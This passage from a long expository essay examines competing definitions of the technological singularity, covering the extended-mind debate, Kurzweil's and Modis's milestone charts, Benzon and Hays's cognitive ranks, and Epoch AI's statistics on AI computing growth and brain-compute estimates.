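Suppose the first round takes a year, with nine months of programming and three months of human learning and judging. If each round doubles the speed of programming but leaves the rest unchanged, successive rounds take 12, 7.5, 5.25 and about 4.1 months. Progress can continue indefinitely, but because every round takes more than three months, the times don't add up to a finite total as they do in Yudkowsky's series. Better methods and training might shorten the three months, which is one reason Engelbart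 wanted to improve methods and training along with the machines. Removing the human delay altogether would require machines to do the learning and judging too, as in the loop Good described.

Engelbart had no measurements of how much each round would gain. The suggestion that three people with the new tools might be ten times as effective as three without them comes from Joe, a character in an imagined demonstration. Engelbart called his central idea a hypothesis, which the research programme was meant to test.

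### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) took up the question of where a mind ends, which Licklider and Engelbart did not need to decide. Andy Clark is a philosopher of cognitive science, and David Chalmers later wrote about the singularity. One of their examples comes from the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit, and so use the screen to do work they could have done in their heads.

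Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as quickly as the computer. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button and the screen do the same work in the same way, so they ask why it should matter that the button and screen are outside the skull. Their answer, now known as the parity principle, is that a part of the world is part of the thinking if it does something people would readily call thinking had it happened in the head.

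Clark and Chalmers extend this from thinking to beliefs in their best-known example. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down new information in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street as well. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, Clark and Chalmers conclude that he believed it too, before he opened the notebook. On their view, a twin of Otto with exactly the same brain who had written "51st Street" by mistake would have a different belief.

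One can accept the argument about Tetris and reject the one about Otto. Clark and Chalmers themselves say that thinking might extend into the world while beliefs, experiences and desires still depend only on the brain. Gertler, a critic, calls the claim about beliefs the more contentious part of the argument.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject both. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, they joke about why a pencil thought that two and two make four, and attribute to Clark the answer that it was coupled to a mathematician. The joke targets the confusion of coupling with constitution. Two things are coupled if each affects the other, but that does not make one part of the other. As the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015) explains, Otto's notebook may help cause his remembering without being part of it. In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, Adams and Aizawa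 also object that their opponents pay too little attention to the "mark of the cognitive", or what makes a process a case of thinking.

The argument about Otto depends on what the notebook does as well as on its connection to him. The pencil is an unfair summary of that argument because it plays no role like that of memory. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, also defends the extended mind against both objections. But a defence based on similar roles has to say how similar they must be. People tend to remember the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle, and a notebook has no such tendency. If details like this count, Otto's notebook is not a memory, but if they don't, it is hard to exclude a library or the whole Internet. Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, identifies this choice as a weakness of arguments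 from parity, which lead either to "cognitive bloat", with far too much counting as mind, or to a deadlock about the right level of detail.

### Why the definition does not need Otto

Dror and Harnad (2008), in *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology*, argue that any boundary wider than the body is arbitrary. A toaster and the bread it toasts can be described as one system or as two interacting things, and the choice doesn't matter. Thinking is different, in their view, because it belongs to someone who can feel. If a law gives every member of the US Congress a migraine, Congress itself does not have an additional one. They conclude in the same way that only the person thinks when a person uses a tool.

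This argument has the awkward consequence that much of what happens in the brain is no more mental than a web search, because people don't feel it happening. Someone who recalls that seven times nine is 63 is aware of the answer but not of how the brain found it. Dror and Harnad therefore doubt that the brain's search is mental, and they leave open whether the unfelt machinery behind a thought could include Google. In reply to objections of this kind, Clark and Chalmers argue that much of thinking is unconscious by anyone's standard, including retrieving memories and processing language.

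The distributed-cognition definition requires only that thinking shift between people and tools, so it applies whether or not the tools count as part of the mind. Dror and Harnad describe a child who has never learned the multiplication tables because a computer is always at hand. In their view, the child is using a tool, while in Clark and Chalmers's view, the computer may be part of the child's mind. Both sides can agree that the computer now does a calculation that earlier children did in their heads. Dror and Harnad also expect technology to change how people think, learn and communicate, which they call "reshaping our minds".

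Accepting the extended mind would even make the definition harder to apply. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, then moving information from his brain to the notebook does not move any thinking outside him. The definition would therefore not count the change once the tool became indispensable. It is better to define the person by the body and then ask what tools, machines and other people do.

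The investigator must still choose a boundary, since a study of a hospital might include its laboratory, its suppliers or the people who wrote its textbooks. But an arbitrary boundary does little harm if the investigator keeps it the same before and after the change. An accountant can compare a firm's costs over ten years without a theory of where the firm really ends. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins could likewise study navigation as the work of people and instruments without asking whether the instruments have beliefs.

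### Three redefinitions

Some authors have used ideas like these to redefine the singularity. The philosopher Alva Noë gives the simplest version in *The Singularity Is Already Here* (2012). He points out that people have extended themselves with tools since the beginning of their history, and that words and pictures structure even their private thoughts. He concludes that human beings are already the artificial intelligence that futurists are waiting for, and writes, "We are the singularity."

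Kyle Munkittrick, a writer on bioethics, proposed a "Cybernetic Singularity" in a 2011 post for *Discover* magazine. He was responding to a dispute that began when the novelist Charles Stross argued that no explosion of machine intelligence was coming. Munkittrick thought both sides had left out people. He defined the singularity as the perfection of the interface between mind and computer, so that neither an observer nor the person could tell where one ended and the other began.

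Munkittrick compared people to the right half of the brain, which he associated with creativity and abstraction, and computers to the left half, which he associated with calculation and recall. He argued that if the two were joined, engineers would not have to reproduce human imagination or face the ethical problems of experimenting on a new form of life. He also expected no sudden take-off, because interfaces would improve gradually and no augmented person would get far ahead of the others.

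Several of Munkittrick's premises about AI have failed. He knew of no program that could do any "right-brain" thinking, but AI systems now write stories, make pictures and suggest ideas for mathematical proofs. He used chess as evidence that a person with a computer is far better than either alone, but the best chess programs no longer benefit from a person's help. He also thought it pointless to build machines to do what people are naturally good at. General-purpose systems that write, converse and program have since become the main products of the largest AI companies.

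His prediction that there would be no sudden take-off has not failed in the same way, but the argument for it is weak. Interfaces might improve slowly for everyone while a few people get access to much better machines. His definition also depends on how well the boundary between person and machine is hidden, which is a poor measure of how much thinking has moved across it. Someone who types questions to an AI system can see exactly where the boundary is, yet the system may frame the problem, suggest the answer and check it. Conversely, an implant that its user never noticed might do only arithmetic.

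Francis Heylighen, a cybernetics researcher at the Free University of Brussels, gave the most developed of the three arguments. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a response to Chalmers's article on the singularity, he argued that intelligence depends on rich interaction with the world through senses and movement, so a program that improves itself in isolation would not become superhumanly intelligent. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge from a "global brain", a self-organizing network of people, computers and other technology. His position is mixed, because he is still looking for superhuman intelligence, as Vinge is, but differs about where it will be found.

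### Can a closed system keep improving?

Heylighen's argument against isolated self-improvement uses an idea from mathematics. If a process keeps taking its own output as its next input, it may settle at a fixed point, a value that the process leaves unchanged. His example is the square root. Starting from 100, repeated square roots give 10, 3.16, 1.78, 1.33, 1.15 and so on, getting closer and closer to 1. Starting from a million leads to the same place. After n steps, a starting number x has become

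x^(1/2ⁿ)

and since the exponent shrinks towards zero, the result approaches 1 for every positive x. By analogy, a mind that works only on its own products would run out of anything new.

The example shows only that a closed process can settle down. Repeated squaring is closed, like taking square roots, but starting from 10 it gives 100, 10,000 and 100 million. Self-improvement could resemble either process, depending on whether each generation gains more or less than the last, which was already the disputed question about Good's machine.

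A better argument for a limit is that machines are finite, though this limit does not matter in practice. A machine with fixed rules, a fixed memory and no input has a finite number of possible states, and once it returns to an earlier one, it repeats itself forever. But a memory of just 300 bits has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible states, and no real machine would have time to go through them all.

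DeepMind's program AlphaZero is also a counterexample. In 2017, it learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time. Heylighen could fairly reply that the rules of chess contain everything there is to know about the game, whereas nobody has a complete rulebook for chemistry or medicine. A closed system may work out more consequences of the information it already has, but it cannot discover by thought alone how a new drug affects the liver.

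This weaker claim is convincing, but it doesn't rule out Good's intelligence explosion. Good's argument doesn't require the machine to be isolated, so the machine can read, run experiments and order parts. Interacting with the world may slow it down because experiments take time, but this is a delay like that of manufacturing chips.

Language models are evidence against the stronger premise, that intelligence has to grow out of an intelligent being's own sensing and moving. They have no bodies and were trained largely on text, yet they can write software and solve difficult problems in mathematics. A defender of Heylighen could reply that people wrote the text and recorded in it what they learned by living in the world, so the models are a product of something like his global brain. That reasonably describes where the models' abilities come from, but it gives up the claim that each intelligent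 system needs rich bodily contact with the world. It also does not show that the next generation of machines will need as much from people as the last one did.

### If people have always thought with tools

The definition has two problems, and Noë's version makes the first especially clear. If thinking with tools is enough for a singularity, then the singularity happened before recorded history, and the word no longer distinguishes one period from another. Engelbart made a similar remark in 1962, writing that in a real sense the development of artificial intelligence "has been going on for centuries". A useful definition has to specify which changes are large enough to count as a singularity.

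Engelbart divided the history of thought into stages. People first learned to handle concepts, and then to replace them with symbols. A shepherd who can count, for example, can remember the number 27 instead of what 27 sheep look like. Later, people moved symbols outside their heads by drawing them in sand or writing them on paper. For the next stage, Engelbart proposed machines that rearrange symbols.

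In the pencil-and-paper stage, the paper stores information and the person does every step of the reasoning. In the next stage, the machine does some of the steps. Counting that change as the singularity would place it around the first computers, or even the first mechanical calculators. The singularity could instead be defined as the point when machines also propose what to do and check whether it worked. The stages distinguish kinds of change, but someone still has to choose which one to call the singularity.

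The general meaning of "singularity", a change for which earlier experience is no longer a guide, helps in choosing between the definitions. When pocket calculators arrived, anyone who knew long division could say what the machine would replace and could check its answers, so experience remained a good guide. Writing changed far more, but it spread over so many generations that each could learn from the one before. A change would be harder to absorb if machines took over much of the proposing and checking in most kinds of intellectual work within one working life. People trained under the old division of labor could then no longer tell what a beginner needs to learn or how to recognize a bad answer.

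"Most" and "much" still need numbers, and any numbers will be partly arbitrary. The definition might require, for example, that machines do more than half of the proposing or checking in more than half of intellectual occupations, within 30 years. A critic could ask why a half and not a third, just as one can ask why Kurzweil's level of computing power is a billion times human intelligence and not a million. But the share of thinking done by machines is a less arbitrary choice, because it measures the change being defined, and anyone can look at what work is like at a third or a half. A level of computing power measures a possible cause of that change, and passing it might have no effect on how anyone thinks.

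Engelbart's brick also suggests testing how far thinking has shifted to tools by taking a profession's machines away. The shift has been modest if its members work a little more slowly, and large if they no longer know which questions to ask or whether an answer is right. Clark and Chalmers likewise observe that removing the external part of a coupled system makes the system less competent, just as removing part of the brain would. The test has to allow for practice, since people who have just lost a familiar tool do worse than people who never had it.

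### If machines do all the thinking

The second problem is that Licklider did not expect his partnership to last. He was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", and he described symbiosis as an interim. A group studying the US Air Force's future research needs had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, although Licklider added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years", which left open whether they would do so later.

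The distributed-cognition definition treats a singularity as a large change in how thinking is divided between people and tools. If machines eventually did all the thinking, that would count as a singularity, because a fall in people's share from half to nothing is a very large change. Thinking might still be distributed, but only among machines. Someone who defines the singularity by Good's explosion might well call this a singularity too. Munkittrick expected a human being at the centre of every augmented mind, but nothing in the idea of distributed thinking ensures this.

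The harder cases come earlier, when people still have a formal role. A manager may approve every plan that a machine produces without being able to tell a good one from a bad one. The removal test can be reversed here by removing the person and leaving the machine. If the plans turn out just as well, the manager was not contributing to the thinking, whatever their legal authority. If the plans get worse, or start to serve aims that nobody wanted, the manager was still contributing.

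A person can choose a goal and leave the rest of the thinking to a machine. Someone who asks a machine for a cure for a disease, and receives one, has supplied what Licklider called the goals and the motivation. The thinking is then barely distributed, though the person's small share determines what the rest is for. A single percentage for the human share would hide this, so anyone who applies the definition should report goals, proposals, checks and decisions separately.

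Licklider's example of the fig tree and the insect, which need each other equally, illustrates the difference between sharing and replacement. If people came to rely on machines for most of their thinking, but the machines would do just as well without them, the division of thinking would have changed enormously. The distributed-cognition definition would count this as a singularity, even though the partnership would no longer be a symbiosis.

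## The historical record as evidence

Defenders of both definitions cite history as evidence, since earlier changes in technology and thinking may show what a much larger one would be like. Kurzweil sees a long series of major events at shrinking intervals. Other authors see a few large changes in how people think, each of which came with a new medium, such as writing, or a new way of organizing groups.

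### Kurzweil's chart of shrinking gaps

Kurzweil relies mainly on a chart in *The Singularity Is Near* called "Countdown to Singularity", which runs from the origin of life to the personal computer. Each point is an event, with the number of years since it happened on the horizontal axis and the number of years until the next event on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten. The gap after the origin of life is two billion years, and the gap between the personal computer and the World Wide Web is fourteen years. The points lie close to a straight line, which Kurzweil takes as evidence that biological evolution and then technology have accelerated continually.

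A line like this appears whenever each event is a fixed fraction as old as the one before. Suppose four events happened 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago. The gaps between them are 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years, so each gap is half the age of the event that begins it:

log(gap) = log(age) − log 2

On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line.

Part of the pattern is automatic. If an event happened 1,000 years ago, the next event on the list must have come less than 1,000 years later, or it would still be in the future. So no point can lie above the diagonal, where the gap to the next event equals the event's age. Points could lie far below the diagonal only if the list included ancient events that were close together, and few lists do. Anyone who chooses about three events for every tenfold step in age will get roughly a straight line.

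Fading memory could produce the same line without any acceleration. Suppose important events have always happened at a steady rate, but someone compiling a list is ten times as likely to include one from 1,000 years ago as one from 10,000 years ago. The list would then thin out with age in the way that produces the line. Kurzweil's choices somewhat fit this pattern. He counts the computer and the personal computer as separate events but puts the first cells with nuclei and the first multicellular organisms in one entry, though a similar list he also uses places them a billion years apart. The sources he lists in *Chart Countdown to Singularity* are mostly studies of fossils and early humans, with an encyclopedia and a computer museum's timeline for recent inventions. They support the dates of the events but not the decision to include them.

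Kurzweil expected to be accused of picking events to fit. He combined fifteen lists, including ones from Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and found the same line with more scatter. He also plotted 28 "canonical milestones", which the physicist Theodore Modis had made by grouping similar events from different lists. This is good evidence that Kurzweil did not create the pattern by himself, but the compilers all looked back from about the same time and may have shared a habit of remembering the recent past in more detail.

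Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, offers a better test of independence. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled a list of 20 turning points without knowing of Modis's work, and the two men had no sources in common. For the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, their lists hardly match. Korotayev nevertheless found that almost the same formula fits both. For Modis's milestones it is

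milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. This is a finite-time singularity in 2029, and Panov's list gives 2027. The formula implies about one milestone per thousand years around AD 29 and one per hundred years around 1829.

Korotayev was struck by how close the two dates are, but either real acceleration or a shared bias towards recent events would produce this agreement. Modis and Panov presented their lists within about a year of each other, and a list with fewer events further back in time will always give a date fairly close to when its author wrote.

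### What happens when the line continues

Kurzweil's chart stopped in the 1970s, so the blogger Kevin Drum extended it to August 2005. In his version, world-changing inventions should have been arriving about a week apart by then. Kurzweil replied by email that extending a chart with two logarithmic axes is not valid, and that the chart was meant only to show acceleration in the past. He is correct, because an axis that measures years before the present cannot extend into the future. The chart therefore does not predict a singularity, despite its title.

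Elsewhere in the book, Kurzweil does predict that the rate of "paradigm shifts", or changes in basic technical approach, doubles every decade. If the rate in 1990 was one per fourteen years, as the gap between the personal computer and the Web suggests, there should have been about eleven more by 2026. This is hard to test because there is no agreed standard for how large a change must be to count as a paradigm shift. A generous count could probably reach eleven by including smartphones, social media, gene editing, mRNA vaccines, language models and so on, but a strict one might include only language models.

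Kevin Kelly made a more general objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, arguing that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. This is right about exponential growth, which has no special date, but not about Korotayev's formula, which gives a gap of about 111 years between milestones in 1800. If the formula is true, Franklin should have found perhaps one milestone in the previous century, not a cluster in his own lifetime. Lists of great events compiled in past centuries could therefore show whether milestones really become more frequent or only seem to because people list more events from their own time. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) answered that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and not a point of infinity. His argument then does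 not need a curve that reaches infinity, but the chart does not show where such a horizon would be.

Population growth shows that a curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted nearly two thousand years of world population to a curve that reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* notes that population stopped following such a curve in the mid-1960s. With the constants in Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto's *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024), the curve gives about 21.5 billion people for 2016, nearly three times the real number.

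Bellina and colleagues add that the predicted date depends heavily on where the data stop. Using population figures up to AD 800, Charlemagne would have predicted a singularity 300 years ahead, while Napoleon, with a thousand more years of data, would have predicted one 30 years ahead. They explain milestones as new combinations of things that already exist. Three elements can be combined in seven ways and four in fifteen, so the number of combinations grows very fast. The model reaches infinity only if time is continuous. When they calculate it one step at a time, which they consider closer to how real systems change, every value stays finite.

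### Modis's forecasts

Modis used his own milestones to argue against the singularity. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, assumes that all the milestones are equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. It follows that

added complexity = constant / gap

so halving a gap doubles the complexity by definition. Modis did not measure complexity in any other way.

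When Modis assumed that added complexity grows exponentially from each milestone to the next, his fit predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, but he saw none. Their absence seemed to count strongly against continued acceleration. A logistic curve, in which growth slows as the total approaches a ceiling, predicted the next two for about 2033 and 2078. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, however, Modis (2025) accepted AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet and dated it to 2023. That is fourteen years after the first date in the exponential forecast and ten years before the first in the logistic one, so neither forecast did well.

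Modis then fitted a new logistic curve to 14 milestones from the domestication of fire to AI, and on this curve the next milestone falls at about 2050. He drew the milestones from 128 events, including 25 that ChatGPT supplied and he checked and edited. He grouped the events into time bins that get wider towards the past, so two ancient events thousands of years apart can merge into one milestone, while recent events a few decades apart stay separate. This grouping helps to produce the shrinking gaps between milestones.

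Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, sees signs that the gaps between milestones are now shrinking more slowly. From the Renaissance onwards, they are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. He infers that the rate of change is near its peak. But he dates one milestone, which combines nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor, to 1949. If he had chosen 1957, the last three gaps would be 54, 38 and 28 years, and each gap would be shorter than the one before. Modis calls his method approximate and heuristic.

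Three authors used very similar lists to forecast different futures. Kurzweil expects acceleration to continue, Modis expects a peak about now, and Korotayev thinks the date in his formula marks the point where change starts to slow. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess objects to the assumption behind such forecasts, that history develops towards a fixed end as an acorn grows into an oak. The chart is also weak support for the computing-power definition, because it shows the time between events such as the first mammals and the invention of agriculture and contains no figures for computation.

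### Benzon and Hays's four ranks

In 1990, William Benzon and the linguist David Hays published a theory that divides history by kinds of thinking. They got the idea from a book that divides the history of music into four ages, and noticed that many other parts of culture seemed to change at the same times. *Redefining the Coming Singularity* (Benzon, 2017) summarizes the theory.

| Rank | Process | Mechanism | Medium | Years ago |
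|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abstraction | Metaphor | Speech | 50,000 |
| 2 | Rationalization | Metalingual definition | Writing | 5,000 |
| 3 | Theory | Algorithm | Calculation | 500 |
| 4 | Model | Control | Computation | 50 |

The process is a kind of thinking, and the mechanism is the conceptual device that makes it possible. The medium lets enough people learn this kind of thinking for it to become routine. At Rank 2, for example, metalingual definition means using words to explain other words. Speakers can do this too, but a written definition stays on the page, where readers can compare it with others and correct it. A culture's rank is the highest one that an influential part of its population can use, and older kinds of thinking continue alongside the new one.

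At each rank, people become able to think about the tools of the previous one. A Renaissance merchant follows an algorithm to divide one number by another, while a programmer compares algorithms and writes new ones. Benzon calls each transition a singularity in Ulam's sense, because people before it could not have imagined the world after it. His view is closer to the distributed-cognition definition, since speech, writing and computers all spread thinking beyond one head. But it is a mixed position, because a new rank requires new concepts as well as a new division of labour.

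Benzon argues that faster computing will not produce the next rank. However fast it ran, a machine doing Aristotle's physics would not arrive at Newton's, nor would one doing Newton's physics arrive at quantum mechanics. Each theory describes the world with different basic concepts, so more speed only gives more answers in the old terms. Like Vinge's example of the dog, this is a good objection to expecting a singularity from speed alone. The objection is weaker for machines that search for new concepts, because more computing might help them succeed sooner.

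Benzon also thought that a superintelligent machine would have to start with an infant's sensory world and build its knowledge layer by layer. Language models are evidence against this and against Heylighen's similar premise, but it is still unknown whether a machine can be the first to think of a new set of concepts.

Each date in the table is a tenth as long ago as the one before it. Continuing the pattern would put Rank 5 five years ago, Rank 6 six months ago, Rank 7 about 18 days ago, and infinitely many ranks before today. Benzon rejects this because people have to think a new system into existence, and they need time to get beyond the one they grew up with. He expects Rank 5 to come from researchers who start thinking about the mechanisms their teachers thought with. This limit would not apply if machines could invent the new systems, so his objection depends on his argument about speed.

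The tenfold pattern also depends on which dates are used. Benzon gives his dates only as crude estimates, and writes that Rank 4 thinking began "perhaps" with Darwin, whose *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859. That date makes the last step a factor of about three. Modis's 2026 list dates spoken language to 300,000 years ago, which would make the first step a factor of sixty.

### Symbols, institutions and AI agents

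In *Contemplating Singularity* (2009), the historian of science Timothy Lenoir places the first "human singularity" at the point when people began using symbols. He follows the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who argued that early toolmakers needed symbols to make promises. Groups that depended on hunting had to agree publicly on who was paired with whom and what they owed each other. Unlike food, which an ape can point at, an obligation has no place or shape, so only a symbol can refer to it. Once people used symbols, those who handled them better had more surviving children, and the brain evolved to suit language.

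Lenoir adds that human brains have changed little in size since *Homo sapiens* appeared between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. He attributes much of the cultural growth since then to pictures, written records and other memory outside the head, and considers the Internet a continuation of the same process. The stable brain size is good evidence that people can become far more capable without better brains. Deacon's account of promises is much harder to check because the fossil record doesn't preserve them.

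A commenter called the essay "something of a bait-and-switch", since it opens with machines that surpass people and then argues that people have always been part machine. The objection is fair, because we can't infer from the long history of thinking with tools whether machines will overtake us.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), members of a Google research team, argue directly from the past to AI in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They claim that each earlier "intelligence explosion" created a new social unit of thought instead of upgrading individual brains. They begin with primates, whose intelligence increased with the size of their groups and not with the difficulty of their habitats. Language then allowed knowledge to build up over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy moved social intelligence into institutions that outlast their members. In their example,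 a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the whole economy, so the system was in a sense more intelligent than he was.

AI is the next step in this sequence, because language models learn from the accumulated record of people communicating. Evans and colleagues expect future intelligence to come from changing groups of people and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks and can copy themselves to share the work. They also cite an experiment in which reasoning models appeared to produce debates within a single chain of thought. They think an intelligence explosion is already under way and will look more like a growing city than a single enormous mind.

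The history of writing and bureaucracy fits their claim well, but the earlier steps fit it less well. The primate research they cite links larger groups to a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, so individual brains improved as social life did. Deacon likewise thought symbols led to larger and differently organized brains. These cases suggest that groups and brains changed together, which is a weaker claim than saying that only the groups mattered.

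Evans and colleagues conclude that society should put as much effort into building institutions for AI agents as into building the agents. Developers now train models largely with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and think it cannot work for billions of agents. They propose roles and rules like those of a courtroom, which functions no matter who the judge and jury are. For example, a labour department's AI might check a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might check the government's risk assessments. They also warn that expecting a single supermind leads to policies against a technology that may never exist.

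Institutions of this kind could be useful whether or not this view of the singularity is right. But the historical argument gives little reason to neglect the danger of a single very capable system. In every earlier case, people did the thinking, so any larger intelligence had to be made of people. Those cases cannot show whether machines that design other machines would still need a society around them.

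### What would count against each reading

There are very few cases. Benzon and Hays have four ranks and therefore three intervals, and Evans and colleagues have three explosions before AI. Modis has more milestones, but their dates are uncertain. He put the domestication of fire at 325,000 years ago in one list and 700,000 in another. Authors also choose the events after they know how things turned out, so a fit to the past is weak evidence until it predicts something new.

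The fairest test of whether the gaps between milestones are shrinking would be to fix the standard for a milestone in advance and let people who don't know the theory apply it. Korotayev's formula predicts milestones in roughly 2012, 2020 and 2024, after the Internet in 1995. Modis counts only one since then, AI in 2023, which is already evidence against the formula if we accept his count. If independent judges found several more milestones before 2050, that would be evidence against Modis's own theory.

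An experiment could refute Benzon's argument about speed. If a system trained only on texts written before 1900 reached the basic ideas of quantum mechanics simply by running for longer, faster thinking within one set of concepts would have produced the next. A failure would be less informative, since the system might lack the experimental results that forced physicists to change their minds.

Evans and colleagues' claim is the hardest to test because they count a debate inside one model as social. If a single machine improved itself until it surpassed everyone, they could say that it contained a society. To make the claim testable, they would have to say beforehand what does not count as a social unit. One possible rule is that a unit's members must be able to work separately and must have different information. A machine that made large advances without such members, and without help from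 people, would then be a clear counterexample.

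## Statistics on computing power

An arithmetic operation is easier to define than a milestone invention, but computing statistics still depend on which operations are added up. At least four series could represent the computing-power definition: performance per dollar, the world's total installed computing power, the computing power of the largest single data centre, and the computation used to train one model. The slowest grows by about 50% a year, and the fastest grows fivefold a year.

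### Four series

Most of the figures come from Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates them from company accounts, satellite images, building permits and chip specifications. Its usual unit is the H100-equivalent, based on the H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a chip as 2.3 H100-equivalents if it can do 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100.

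| Series | Latest value | Growth per year | Range for the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar | 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, end of 2025 | 1.49-fold | 1.36 to 1.66 |
| Installed computing | 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents running, end of 2025 | about threefold in 2025 | no interval published |
| Largest data centre | 1.5 million H100-equivalents, November 2026 | 3.3-fold | 2.3 to 5.1 |
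| Training of one model | about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, spring 2026 | fivefold | 4 to 6 |

Bit-operations are operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so they allow comparison between chips that work at different precisions. Epoch AI's average weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. Average performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Google's TPU v6e offered about two and a half times the average, but Google pays only its manufacturing partners for that chip, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's high margin. Price trends therefore reflect profit margins as well as technology.

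Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number running at 12 to 16 million, since new chips take time to install. The growth rate depends on the years included. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Its earlier fit, which starts in 2022 and so includes the surge after ChatGPT, gives 3.3-fold (90 percent interval 2.7 to 4.1). Epoch AI also finds that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

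The largest data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). In early 2025, the leading systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI based its growth rate for the record on only ten observations, and calculated the range in the table by randomly varying the data within their likely errors. It expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until late 2027, when one in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, should reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents. If the singularity were defined as one site reaching three million H100-equivalents, its date would depend on how quickly the Cedar Rapids site is built.

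Training computation is a total rather than a speed. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary is for xAI's Grok 4. The fivefold growth applies to leading language models since 2020, while Epoch AI found that training computation for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), developers use more chips, better chips and longer runs, but most of the growth comes from higher spending. Companies often keep these figures secret, and data on their leading models are sparse after early 2025.

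Higher spending also explains most of the growth in installed computing. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing as the year before, spending must be growing about 1.7-fold a year. This matches the 70 percent yearly growth in investment by the largest cloud companies. Yearly investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. If it kept growing at 70 percent a year, it would equal all of today's world output in less than nine years. Epoch AI concludes that computing cannot keep growing this fast unless AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

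A finite-time singularity would require doubling times that keep getting shorter. Epoch AI fits ordinary exponentials to these series, and the clearest change of pace is slower growth in chip sales after 2023. The data don't support the argument that computers will speed up their own improvement, but they don't refute it either, because a slightly faster-than-exponential curve looks exponential over a few years.

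That argument also depends on the computing power available for AI research, which none of the four series measures. OpenAI had access to about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million two years later, roughly fourfold growth each year. The 1.7 million were still only 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating total, and OpenAI used some of them to serve customers.

### How many brains is a data centre?

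Operations per second mean little to most people, so writers convert them into brain equivalents. Moravec made one of the best-known estimates in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), starting from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so Moravec estimated that matching all of it would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

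Estimating the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina by size assumes that the rest of the brain does as much work per gram as the retina. The brain has less than a thousand times as many nerve cells as the retina, so scaling by cell count gives about 10¹² per second, a hundredth of the estimate by size.

Joseph Carlsmith's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), compares several methods. One starts from the synapses, the connections through which nerve cells signal to each other. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 times and once per second on average. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal. At the low end,

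10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP per second

and at the high end,

10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to do the brain's tasks, given the right software. He put the chance that those tasks require more than 10²¹ FLOP per second at less than 10 percent.

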